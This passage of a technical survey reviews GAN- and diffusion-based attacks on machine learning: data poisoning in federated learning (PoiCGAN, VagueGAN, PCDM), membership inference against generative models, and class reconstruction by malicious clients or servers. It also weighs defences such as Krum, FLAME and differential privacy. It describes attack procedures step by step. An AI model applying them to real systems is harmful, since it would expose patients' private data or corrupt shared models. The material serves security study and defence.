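To satisfy this discriminator, a generator that receives the label "patches" has to draw scratches. Every image it makes comes with the wrong label already attached. Genuine patches also count as real under that label, so in principle the generator could draw those. But each training batch has as many scratches as all other classes put together. With six classes drawn evenly, the discriminator sees five scratches labelled "patches" for every genuine patch. (Liu and colleagues print a generator loss, −log(1 − D), that would reward the generator for being caught. The −log D that they give for an ordinary conditional GAN fits their description.)

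PoiCGAN, like VagueGAN, works best with a generator that is only partly trained. According to Liu and colleagues, simply relabelling real scratch images produces updates that conflict with those of honest clients, which lowers the attack's success rate. Training the GAN for too many steps causes the same problem, because its images then look like real scratches. After too few steps, the images are too crude to teach the model anything about scratches. On one dataset, 200 steps gave the best balance, with an 80% success rate and almost 90% accuracy on the main task.

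In the body of the PoiCGAN paper, the attack's average success rate is 83.97%, which is 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points higher than the three baselines. The abstract wrongly describes this as "an attack success rate 83.97% higher than baseline methods". The abstract's "less than 8.87%" loss of accuracy is also in percentage points, since average accuracy over the three datasets fell from 94.0% to 85.13%. The baselines lost more than 20 points.

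Those datasets cover steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures. Of the 20 clients, 40% were malicious, and ten took part in each round. From round 50 on, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned data.

Liu and colleagues tried three defences, each on a different dataset:

| Defence and dataset | PoiCGAN's success rate | Baselines' success rates | Accuracy under PoiCGAN | Accuracy under baselines |
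|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, power lines | 56.5% | 8.7–13.0% | 86.2% | 86.2–88.6% |
| RLR, steel | 70.0% | 25.0–55.0% | 77.3% | 82.0–88.0% |
| Krum, textures | 75.0% | 10.0–25.0% | 87.8% | 86.3–91.8% |

PoiCGAN has a much higher success rate than the baselines in every comparison, but the rates sometimes come from few test images. The rates on power lines are consistent with 13 successes out of 23 images, against two or three for the baselines. On steel, the clean model was 94.4% accurate, so any server that tests its model would notice a fall to 77.3%. That is also the lowest accuracy of the four attacks, although Liu and colleagues describe the effect on the main task as similar.

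### A diffusion model on the same measures

*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Most of VagueGAN's creators also worked on PCDM. At each step, PCDM adds a random "poisoning vector" whose average and spread the attacker can set. It takes a few large steps (20 in most experiments), where a standard model takes 1,000 or more. The large steps leave noise in the image, which is again intended. Each sample has a label copied from the real data.

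Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 chosen per round, and measured the accuracy of the shared model under seven attacks. These are the points of accuracy it lost when every client's data had the same mix of classes, with 5% and then 30% of clients malicious:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 3.4 | 2.7 / 9.0 |
| PoisonGAN | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 3.6 | 2.9 / 8.8 |
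| VagueGAN | 0.1 / 1.2 | 1.4 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 16.3 |
| PCDM | 0.2 / 1.6 | 2.2 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 18.4 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which makes it much harder to learn and easier to disrupt. PCDM and VagueGAN each did more damage on it in four of the eight combinations of data distribution and share of malicious clients, although Sun and colleagues state that PCDM is consistently more effective, particularly on CIFAR-100. When clients held different mixes of classes and 30% were malicious, VagueGAN reduced the model's performance by 18.3 points and PCDM by 16.2. On the other datasets, PCDM nearly always did more damage, usually by less than a point.

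The row for PoisonGAN is weak evidence about the original attack, because Sun and colleagues implemented it as label flipping with extra images from an off-the-shelf GAN. PoisonGAN's main advantage is that it can make samples of a class the client lacks. Their clients already had data to flip, so this advantage was not tested.

The stronger case for PCDM is its stealth. When Sun and colleagues projected the clients' models onto a plane, PCDM's malicious models were spread out like the honest ones, while VagueGAN's were concentrated in a small part of the honest cluster. The researchers attribute this concentration to mode collapse, in which the generator produces too little variety, making the resulting models too similar to one another.

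VagueGAN has little speed advantage over PCDM. On a data-centre graphics processor, producing 3,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images took 189 seconds with VagueGAN (including training), 211 seconds with PCDM and 1,445 seconds with a standard diffusion model.

### Robust aggregation

Plain averaging lets one client move the result by any amount. Suppose four honest clients return 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45 for some parameter and a fifth returns 5.0. The average is 1.34, but the median is 0.43. Robust aggregation means using the median or another rule that limits what a minority of clients can do.

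Krum compares whole updates. For each client, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them. Krum's guarantee holds only if a round has more than 2f + 2 clients, where f is the number of malicious ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, four of the ten clients were malicious, so the 75% success rate against Krum was measured with one client fewer than the guarantee requires. With three hospitals, the guarantee would not hold against even one attacker.

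Newer rules combine several tests. SignGuard compares the direction and size of updates. FLAME groups similar updates, limits their influence and adds noise. LASA discards the less important entries of each update, then filters the rest layer by layer, so it can reject a client's update in one layer and still use it in another.

Sun and colleagues tested three of these rules against PCDM, using a larger network than before. The figures are the shared model's accuracy in per cent:

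| Aggregation | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.25 | 84.73 | 65.99 | 55.26 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51 | 82.79 | 52.66 | 50.68 |
| SignGuard | 89.90 | 85.32 | 63.64 | 56.83 |
| LASA | 91.95 | 85.84 | 63.96 | 61.15 |

Their conclusion that PCDM is a substantial threat to every defence tested is too strong. On CIFAR-100, LASA cut the accuracy loss from 10.7 points to 2.8. The attack reduced accuracy even less with Multi-Krum, but Multi-Krum discards so many honest updates that the model under attack was only 50.68% accurate, compared with 55.26% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, none of the defences gained more than about a point over plain averaging.

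All these rules rely on malicious updates standing out, so a good generator makes attacks harder to detect. If the fifth client returns 0.50 where it once returned 5.0, no sensible rule would exclude it. Honest clients also differ from one another, so a hospital that treats a rare disease may send the most unusual update in the round. A strict filter would then remove data that no other hospital has.

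### Screening clients and their data

A server can also look for malicious clients and exclude them. The simplest methods reduce each update to a few numbers and flag the outliers, which works well against label flipping. This would be harder against PoiCGAN, because on the power-line data the centre of its malicious models was about 5.6 to 6.5 times closer to the centre of the honest models than the baseline attacks' was.

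The defence that comes with VagueGAN, model consistency-based defence (MCD), reviews the distribution of each client's parameters over several rounds. It flags clients whose models are too similar, rather than outliers, because real data vary more than a GAN's output. Sun and colleagues compared eight detection methods on Fashion-MNIST and found that MCD did relatively well against noise and GAN-based attacks but failed to detect PCDM. So MCD relies on the low variety of one kind of generator's output, and an attacker can evade it by changing generators.

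Testing how a client's model performs may be a more reliable defence than inspecting its parameters. A server with its own clean data can measure each model's accuracy directly. *PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first presented at a conference in 2019, describes a defence for servers without such data. The server trains a GAN to produce test data and drops clients whose models fall below a set accuracy on them. *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Detect Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zafar, Toor and Teixeira) also uses a GAN for defence. An accuracy threshold suits attacks that reduce accuracy broadly. To catch PoiCGAN, the server would have to check each class separately, because one bad class among many barely changes the average.

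### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of these results depend on a large share of malicious clients. PoiCGAN's main results are for 40% malicious clients, and its success rate falls as that share shrinks. With 5% malicious clients, VagueGAN lowered the shared model's accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, drops that whoever runs the server could easily attribute to chance.

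Attackers may control a far smaller share of clients in real systems. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an attacker who poisons data in a large deployed system could control about 0.1% of clients at most. In a system with a million phones, that is 1,000 phones, compared with 400,000 at 40%. They also found that even simple, lightweight defences make federated learning highly robust to attacks on overall accuracy.

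When only 0.1% of clients are malicious, they achieve little because they are either rarely selected or have little weight in the average. If the server picks ten clients at random each round, only about one round in 100 includes a malicious client, and honest training in the other 99 has time to repair the damage. If it picks 1,000, a typical round includes one malicious client, whose update has a thousandth of the total weight. The attacker could scale up the update to compensate, but it would have to be 1,000 times its normal length, and a simple cap on update length would stop it. Better generated samples don't change this, because realism helps a poisoned update get into the average but doesn't increase its weight.

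The shares of compromised clients in these experiments are plausible for small groups. If one of three hospitals is compromised, it makes up a third of the clients and takes part in every round. But the hospitals know one another and could agree in advance to let an auditor inspect each hospital's training data, which no operator of a million phones could arrange.

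## How does a GAN help reveal whether a record was used in training?

In membership inference, a GAN may be the attacker's tool, the model under attack, or both. Membership is harder to infer from a GAN than from a classifier, because a generator returns only new samples and gives no confidence score for an existing record. For example, a hospital might train a generator on scans of patients with a rare eye disease and publish it so that researchers can use synthetic scans. An insurer who has a patient's scan would get no score from the generator to help determine whether that scan was in the training set.

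### Ranking records with a discriminator

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. The attacker has candidate records and knows that n of them were in the training set, but not which ones.

The white-box attack needs the victim's discriminator, which might leak in a data breach. The attacker scores every candidate record with the discriminator and names the n highest-scoring records as members. This works when the discriminator has overfitted.

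Owners normally discard the discriminator after training, so the black-box attacker has to make a substitute:

1. Collect samples from the victim's generator.
2. Train a new GAN on them, treating the victim's samples as the "real" data.
3. Score the candidates with the new GAN's discriminator and name the top n, as before.

The new discriminator learns to give high scores to anything that resembles the victim model's output. If the victim has overfitted, its output is unusually similar to its training records, so those records also score highly. The victim can be any generative model, since the attacker needs only its samples.

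Hayes and colleagues used a DCGAN as the attacker's model. They tested the attacks on photographs of faces, on CIFAR-10 and on retina scans from a study of diabetic eye disease. These are their best results:

| Attack | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Black-box | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Black-box, with some memberships already known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
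| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Accuracy here is the share of the n chosen records that were members, so guessing scores 10% or 20% instead of the usual 50%. The black-box attack is four times as accurate as guessing on faces but barely better on retina scans. The third row assumes a well-informed attacker who already knows 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members, which for the faces is about 400 members and 3,600 non-members.

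The retina results probably overstate how well the attack works. The training set consisted of the scans that showed moderate to severe disease, and the non-members were the remaining scans, which showed mild disease or none. A discriminator could therefore separate the two groups by the severity of disease, without detecting whether a particular scan was used in training. One would expect the jump from 22% to 81% if the attacker's discriminator learned to do this from the known memberships.

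The faces and CIFAR-10 images do not have this problem, because Hayes and colleagues chose those training sets at random. The results on these images show how much the attack depends on overfitting. After 400 passes through the training data, the white-box attack was 100% accurate against a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 but only 19% accurate against BEGAN, a variant that overfits less.

The black-box attack took about 42 minutes and used 1.6 million samples from the victim model. Hayes and colleagues estimated the cost at $2,352, based on Google's prices for querying a classifier.

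### Rebuilding the record with the generator

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on attackers who have no discriminator. The attack searches for the victim generator's closest possible match to a candidate record. A close match suggests that the record was in the training set.

The search depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can only collect samples takes the one nearest to the record from, say, 20,000. One who can also choose the latent vectors can adjust them step by step to bring the output closer to the record. With white-box access, the attacker can follow the gradient, which is faster and usually finds a closer match. For face photographs, the distance between the output and the record combines pixel differences with differences between features that a neural network extracts.

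Some pictures are easy for any generator to copy. A plain portrait against a white wall may have a close match even if the victim never trained on it. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference GAN, which the attacker trains on similar data that do not include the victim's training set:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = \underbrace{L(x,\, \hat{x}_{\text{victim}})}_{\text{distance to the victim's best copy}} - \underbrace{L(x,\, \hat{x}_{\text{reference}})}_{\text{distance to the reference's best copy}}$$

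Two invented portraits show the effect:

| Portrait | Victim's distance | Reference's distance | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, not in the training set | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hat and crowded background, in the training set | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The plain portrait looks more like a member until the attacker applies the correction and sees that the victim copies the crowded portrait much better than a similar generator does.

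Chen and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member scores as more likely to be a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5. Against PGGAN, a GAN that generates faces, the uncorrected attack gave these results:

| Training photographs | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has samples only | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
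| Attacker has the generator's parameters | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The size of the training set affects the attack's success far more than the attacker's level of access does. The attack is almost perfect with 512 training photographs and close to guessing with 20,000. Medical data is therefore more vulnerable, because medical datasets are often small. On records of intensive-care patients, the corrected attack on a WGAN-GP, using only generated samples, reached 0.89 with 1,024 patients in the training set and 0.56 with 8,192.

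The correction helps most when the attacker has the generator's parameters. For PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces, it raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68. The 0.59 is higher than the 0.55 above because this test used an easier split, in which all of a person's photographs were either in or out of the training set. In a few cases in Chen and colleagues' tables, the correction made no difference or made the attack slightly worse, although they state that it improves the attack in every case.

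An attacker with PGGAN's discriminator would do even better, as LOGAN's white-box attack reached 0.91 in the same test. With only samples, LOGAN reached 0.56 by training a new GAN on them, while the corrected GAN-Leaks attack reached 0.54 by looking for the nearest sample. Training a GAN on the victim's output therefore gave little improvement over the nearest-sample search.

Chen and colleagues also trained PGGAN with the noise used for differential privacy. This lowered the white-box attack's AUC from 0.68 to 0.59 and made training ten times slower. The noise was so weak that ε exceeded 10 billion, which gives effectively no formal privacy guarantee, but stronger noise ruined the generated images. Hayes and colleagues found the same trade-off with a DCGAN. Setting ε to 1.5 reduced their white-box attack to guessing, but any ε below 10 produced very poor samples.

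A third early attack, proposed in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019), counts how many generated samples fall close to the candidate record. The paper also proposed a version for regulators who want to know whether a model's owner used a whole dataset without permission. It found GANs less vulnerable than variational autoencoders, another type of generative model.

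Data owners now use all three methods as audits. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* applied them to synthetic gene-activity data, assuming an attacker who has the released data but not the generator. One of its two datasets had too few records to set any aside as a reference, so the corrected version of GAN-Leaks could not run on it.

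### Testing one attribute at a time

A close copy of a whole picture is hard to find at high resolution, because two faces that look alike can differ in millions of pixel values. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute-Based Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses on GANs*, therefore compare separate attributes, such as the nose, hair and smile. They expect this to work best on GANs with separable latent codes, where different parts of the code control different attributes.

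The attacker trains a classifier for each of nine attributes and collects 100,000 generated faces. For each attribute of the candidate photograph, the attacker looks for a generated face that matches it very closely. If more than half the attributes have such a match, the attacker concludes that the photograph was in the training data. With white-box access, the attacker searches for a latent vector that reproduces each attribute.

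The attacks targeted two StyleGANs. One was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, and the other on FFHQ, the more varied set of 70,000 faces released with StyleGAN. An attacker who had only generated samples and looked for the closest match reached an AUC of 0.644 on the CelebA-HQ model and 0.541 on the FFHQ model. White-box access raised these to 0.697 and 0.623.

In these tests, the members came from one dataset and the non-members from the other. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, since a real attacker seldom has non-members that closely match the training set. But using two datasets also makes the scores hard to interpret. A generator trained on celebrities should reproduce celebrities' hair and smiles better than those of the general public, even if it hasn't memorised anyone. They say that the nine attributes follow the same distribution in both datasets,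 but the attack would also work if the distributions differed. In a more convincing test, they trained a StyleGAN on 2,048 celebrity photographs and drew the non-members from the same distribution, and their attack still did better than GAN-Leaks.

Sun and colleagues cite InfoGAN as an example of a GAN that learns separable codes without labels, but they neither attack it nor use it to carry out an attack.

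### Making training data for the attack

In federated learning, the target is usually a classifier. A malicious client wants to train a second model, called a membership classifier, that uses the shared model's response to a record to predict whether the record was in the training set. Training it requires many examples of both members and non-members, but the client has only its own data, so it uses a GAN to make up for the missing examples.

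*GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020) describes a client that follows the rules of the system and uses a GAN to produce more varied examples. The paper reports 98% attack accuracy. Generated examples have no class labels, so *ALGANs* (Xie, Chen and Zhang, 2022) added active learning, which selects the examples most worth labelling. Generated examples were also never in anyone's training set, so to get examples of members, the client could train its own imitation of the shared model on some of them and hold back the rest.

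A related attack tests whether a person's data, rather than a single record, were used in training. *Subject level membership inference attack via data augmentation* reports that its GAN-assisted version improved the AUC by 12.6% to 16.8% over the classical attack.

*Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that infers which client a record came from. It assumes that every client announces its classes and that no two clients share a class. As in PoisonGAN, the attacker uses the global model as a discriminator to generate images, here of every class. The attacker labels the images with that model, trains a classifier on them and applies the classifier to the records in question. If the predicted class is one that the victim announced, the attacker marks the record "IN".

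The attack checks whether a record belongs to a class that a client holds, whereas membership inference usually checks whether the record itself was used in training. If one of the three hospitals had announced that it held class 17, the attack would mark any recognisable photograph of patient 17 as "IN", even one taken yesterday that no hospital had used. The test could not reveal this error because every candidate record came from some client's training data.

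The GAN also seems unnecessary here, because the attacker already has the global model, which was 99.45% accurate on MNIST and could predict the class directly. Instead, the attack uses that model to label generated images and trains a second classifier to imitate it. With five clients, the attack worked well when the victim held one or two classes and less well when it held three or five.

More recent work on federated learning relies more on the updates themselves. *FedMIA* (2025) combines updates from all clients and many rounds in a statistical test and reports better results than other membership attacks. A malicious server could use it more easily than a client could.

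### Why average accuracy misleads

Most of these results are averages over many records. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object that an average does not show whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They argue for measuring the share of members an attack flags (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate). Most earlier attacks did poorly on this test.

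The reason is clearest when members are rare. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 candidate records, and 1,000 of them (1%) were in the training set. The table compares three possible attacks. The last column gives the accuracy each would have in a typical test, where half the records are members.

| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged records that are members | Accuracy in a half-and-half test |
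|---|---|---|---|
| 980 (98%) | 1,980 (2%) | 33% | 98% |
| 100 (10%) | 99 (0.1%) | 50% | 55% |
| 100 (10%) | 10 (0.01%) | 91% | 55% |

The attack with 98% accuracy is wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags. The last attack looks barely better than guessing on average, but it exposes 100 people with near certainty. Accuracy would be even less informative on the insurer's own records, where an attack that flags no one would be 99% accurate.

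The same arithmetic applies to LOGAN, whose black-box attack on faces found 40% of the members and wrongly flagged about 6.7% of the non-members. At those rates, the insurer would flag 400 members and about 6,600 non-members, so fewer than 6% of the flagged people would be members. A stricter threshold would probably help, because the records LOGAN ranked highest were the most likely to be members.

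Carlini and colleagues also introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains models to estimate how probable the target's response would be if the record had been in the training set and how probable it would be if it had not, then compares the two. They found LiRA ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. GAN-Leaks makes a rougher version of this comparison, using a single reference model trained without the record.

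*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA lost much of its advantage against models trained to avoid overfitting. When members were rare, the share of flagged records that were members fell from nearly 100% to much less. The records flagged at the strictest thresholds also varied between runs, although the overall ranking was more stable. An auditor who runs the attack once could therefore miss records that another run would flag.

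### The risk to individual patients

In June 2026, Knolle and colleagues published a study of medical models in *Nature* showing that average privacy risk can conceal large differences between patients. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that the researchers attacked models built on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and another of 377,110 chest radiographs. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, describes the work as one of the first patient-level privacy audits of medical AI.

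Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) reports that the attacks failed on a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty. Patients from groups that were under-represented in the data were especially exposed, and larger models leaked more information.

This is consistent with the finding that LiRA is weaker than researchers had believed, because an attack can fail on most patients and still identify a few. Those few may be the patients whose data look least like everyone else's, and a low average risk does not protect them.

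Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior researchers, lists three things an attacker needs: access to the model, the record in question, and computers running models based on the same type of data. He does not list a GAN. Needing the record limits the threat, since the attacker must already have the patient's scan or blood test, for example from a cyberattack. The attack then reveals the context in which the record was used. A routine blood test may not reveal cancer, but proof that it was used to train a model for predicting the success of cancer treatment makes it likely that the patient has or had the disease.

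## How can a participant use a GAN to see what another participant's data look like?

In class representation inference, the attacker has no data from a class and wants to know what its members look like, whereas membership inference starts with a record the attacker already holds. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) showed in *Deep Models Under the GAN* that an ordinary participant in joint training could use a GAN for class representation inference. They believed this was the first malicious use of GANs, although Hu and Tan published MalGAN in the same year.

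The attacker uses the shared classifier, which has learned from the other participants' data, as the discriminator and needs to add only a generator.

### The attack on a digit classifier

Suppose two participants train a digit classifier together. The victim has images of 3s and 1s. The attacker has only 1s and wants to see the victim's 3s. Participants agree on the labels in advance, so the attacker knows the class of 3s exists. The attacker also declares a label c, for which it has no genuine images.

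Both follow the normal procedure until the shared model is reasonably accurate. They then repeat these steps:

1. The victim downloads the shared model, trains it on its 3s and 1s, and uploads the changes.
2. The attacker downloads the new model and keeps a copy as its discriminator.
3. The attacker trains a generator to make images that this copy classifies as 3s.
4. The attacker labels those images c and adds them to its own training data.
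5. The attacker trains its local model on the mixture and uploads the changes as usual.

The generator in step 3 learns to lower −log f(3 | G(z)), where f is the current shared model. Training the generator alone would be a passive attack. The false label makes the attack active, and *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) describes the active attack as particularly powerful because it influences every participant's training.

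The false label works by recreating the contest inside a GAN. Together, the two participants train the shared model to raise

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{victim's 3s}}[\log f(3 \mid x)]}_{\text{the victim's contribution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\log f(c \mid G(z))]}_{\text{the attacker's contribution}}$$

This is a discriminator's objective, with "3" meaning real and c meaning fake. The victim supplies the real images without knowing it.

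In an invented example, the shared model gives one of the victim's 3s a probability of 0.90 of being a 3. After the attacker uploads its changes, that probability falls to 0.60 because the model now assigns more probability to class c. The victim's loss on the image rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so its next round of training concentrates on the features that separate its 3s from the fakes, perhaps the shape of the lower curve. The attacker downloads the updated model, and its generator learns to draw that curve.

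### Digits and faces

In their MNIST test, Hitaj and colleagues gave the victim the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker the digits 5 to 9. They gave the model an eleventh output for generated images. The generator, based on DCGAN, produced images resembling the victim's digits, even when the participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters.

The experiments also used the AT&T face dataset, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people. The attacker and the victim each had photographs of 20 people, and the attacker obtained recognisable but noisier faces. Uploading fewer parameters made the shared model much less accurate on this small dataset and also made the attacker's faces worse.

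In a larger test with 41 participants, each of the 40 honest ones held photographs of one person. The attacker had no data, so it trained only on its own generator's output, but it still reconstructed the victim's face.

Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on 0s and 3s with and without the false label. The label made the images much clearer after only 50 epochs per participant, and the shared model also learned faster. The generator began to produce good images once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

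This evidence consists of pictures that readers must judge by eye. Showing each generated digit beside the most similar training image helps, but there is no success rate. The procedure also differs from ordinary federated learning because participants took turns updating the model, so the server did not average the attacker's changes with 40 others.

### The dispute over differential privacy

Hitaj and colleagues argue that record-level differential privacy does not address their attack. Their reasoning has five premises:

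1. A model that classifies a class accurately must contain information about what distinguishes that class.
2. Every participant receives the model during training and can use a GAN to turn this information into samples.
3. Record-level differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but not the pattern that many records share.
4. Noise strong enough to hide the shared pattern would also stop the model from learning the class.
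5. Samples can violate the victim's privacy even if none of them is a training record.

The attack therefore does not break the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Hitaj and colleagues object to how earlier researchers had used differential privacy in joint training, where the guarantee protected individual records.

With noise added to the uploads, the attack worked at privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter and failed at 0.01, where the model itself did not learn. This fits the fourth premise, but the successful tests involved almost no formal protection. For one parameter, a budget of 10 lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of about 22,000. The digit model has roughly 100,000 parameters, so uploading a tenth of them at that budget uses a total of about 100,000 per epoch. Even the test at 0.01 had a total of about 1,000, because it uploaded every parameter.

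Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that such large privacy budgets may offer little protection. Better methods could already train useful models with a single-digit total budget. The researchers say the attack would work against those methods too, but they did not test this.

The third premise is still sound for large classes. A model can learn what 6,000 images in a class have in common while depending very little on any one of them. The premise is less certain for the AT&T faces, because a record-level guarantee of 0.1 still amounts to a guarantee of 1 for all ten photographs of a person. But a model under such a strict limit would probably not learn to recognise anyone.

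Hitaj and colleagues conclude that joint training is less desirable than the centralised training it was meant to replace, because any participant can attack the others. They consider how many attackers there could be, but not how much each one sees. A central service would receive every original photograph, while a malicious participant gets imitations of one class.

### Does the output reveal private records?

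Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, dispute the fifth premise. A useful model always reveals something about its training data, so they count this as a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training records than about other members of the same class.

By that standard, the digit and face tests prove little. Handwritten 9s look alike, so a generated 9 resembles the victim's 9s and everyone else's. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so any good likeness resembles that person's training photographs. Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies faces by gender and obtained generic female faces, which didn't reveal whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. The researchers found no evidence that the GAN could distinguish a training record from another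 member of its class.

They also point out that the false label works by fitting the model's representation of a class closely to one participant's data, which requires that participant to own all the data for the class. They knew of no real system where one participant did.

The objection is convincing about training records, but a likeness can do harm even if it isn't a copy of one. For example, it could show another hospital what patient 17 looks like. It is also plausible that only one hospital would have photographs of patient 17.

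Some information can leak even when the members of a class vary. Hitaj and colleagues ran a DCGAN on the horse photographs in CIFAR-10 and noted that the blurry results would show an attacker that the class contained animals, probably horses, even if its label were a meaningless code. They accept that the harm depends on the data. Imitations of ordinary medical records may reveal nothing of interest, but if every imitation shows a cancer diagnosis, the attacker has learned something about the victim's patients.

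### Would user-level privacy solve the problem?

Hitaj and colleagues said user-level or device-level differential privacy would stop their attack, but they did not know how to build a practical system with this protection.

This protection inevitably makes the model bad at recognising a class when one participant holds all the examples of it. Suppose only one hospital has photographs of patient 17, and a model trained without that hospital has a 1% chance of recognising a given picture of them. With a user-level ε of 1 and a δ of zero, adding the hospital can raise that chance to at most 2.72%. The attacker's generator therefore gets almost no guidance about patient 17, but the check-in desks can't recognise the patient either.

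If thousands of participants have data for the same class, the model can learn the class without depending much on any of them. A GAN could still generate a typical example of the class, but the image would reveal little about any one participant. User-level privacy therefore suits large systems, where this attack does the least harm.

Small groups also need more noise, because the amount needed in the average is inversely proportional to the number of participants. A group of 30 needs 100 times as much as a group of 3,000. Melis and colleagues tried to train their gender classifier with participant-level privacy, but the classifier failed to learn with any number of participants they tried, up to 30. They expect reasonable accuracy only with at least thousands of participants.

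### A malicious server that targets one client

A malicious client can't easily tell whose data it is imitating, but the server receives each client's update separately. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* uses this advantage in an attack called mGAN-AI (multi-task GAN for Auxiliary Identification).

The discriminator in mGAN-AI has the same layers as the shared model, except that its output layer predicts whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim. The last prediction is new, and it pushes the generator towards images that are typical of the victim and not just of the class.

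The server has no client images to teach the discriminator about identity, so it searches for synthetic images that would have produced each client's update, a form of gradient inversion. It labels the images computed from the victim's update "victim" and the rest "other". To teach the discriminator whether an image is real, the server uses auxiliary data, such as the test set it uses to monitor training.

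In the passive form, the server runs federated learning honestly while also training its own GAN. Each round, it resets the discriminator to the current shared model plus the victim's update. In the active form, the server sends the victim a separate copy of the model that no other client trains. Updates to this copy come only from the victim, so the attack no longer has to distinguish the victim's data from other clients' data.

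Two tests, each with ten clients, checked whether the passive attack could recover features specific to the victim's data. In the MNIST test, the victim's digits were rotated, and so were the reconstructed digits. In the AT&T test, the victim's photographs showed two people wearing glasses, while other clients had photographs of the same people without them. The attack reconstructed both people wearing glasses and produced badly distorted faces for everyone else.

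These results partly answer Melis and colleagues, because rotation and glasses distinguished the victim's data from the rest of the class. But the experimenters had given all of the victim's data one obvious trait, and photographs from real hospitals might differ in less visible ways.

A third test, with 20 clients and the AT&T face images, compared attacks by their inception scores. The score is higher when an image classifier assigns each generated image to one class with high probability and the images are spread across many classes.

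| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, active | 1.61 |
| mGAN-AI, passive | 1.42 |
| Attack by Hitaj and colleagues | 1.18 |
| Model inversion without a GAN | 1.01 |

The active attack's images have a higher inception score than the real photographs, so the score doesn't measure resemblance to the victim. But the pictures support the same ranking. The attack by Hitaj and colleagues did not produce recognisable faces, and it made the shared model's accuracy swing widely. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* attributes the failure to averaging, which reduced the effect of the false label. The active form of mGAN-AI lowered the shared model's accuracy slightly, and the passive form didn't affect it.

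### Can a client still attack when the server averages updates?

*Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (Huang, Lei and Xiang, 2023) reports, by contrast, that its cross-client GAN attack (C-GANs) succeeds with ordinary federated averaging and with three newer training algorithms, though its performance depends on the conditions. The attack closely follows the original, but the attacker labels its fake samples with a class it already holds, so the model doesn't need an extra output.

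The conflicting results suggest that the attack is possible under averaging but unreliable. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the original attack needed careful tuning and "tricky timing". Using a different GAN may help. *Inference attacks based on GAN in federated learning* compared attackers using a conditional GAN, a control GAN and a WGAN on faces and CIFAR-10, and found the WGAN the most stable. Stability makes a generator easier to train but does not necessarily bring its images closer to the victim's.

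Huang and colleagues propose a defence, Fed-EDKD, that limits the attacker's influence. The server keeps the clients' models separate and combines their outputs, so a malicious client directly controls only its own part of the combined model, whereas under averaging its update affects every parameter. The server then trains a smaller model to imitate the combined one and sends that to the clients. Huang and colleagues report that this greatly weakens the attack and reduces accuracy only slightly.

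The defence has two weaknesses. First, the attacker still receives an accurate classifier each round, so it can run the passive attack, although Hitaj and colleagues' tests suggest that the images would be less clear. Second, the server must see every client's model separately, which is what a malicious server needs for mGAN-AI. The server also builds a generator that imitates the clients' data to train the smaller model.

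### Bank customers and network traffic

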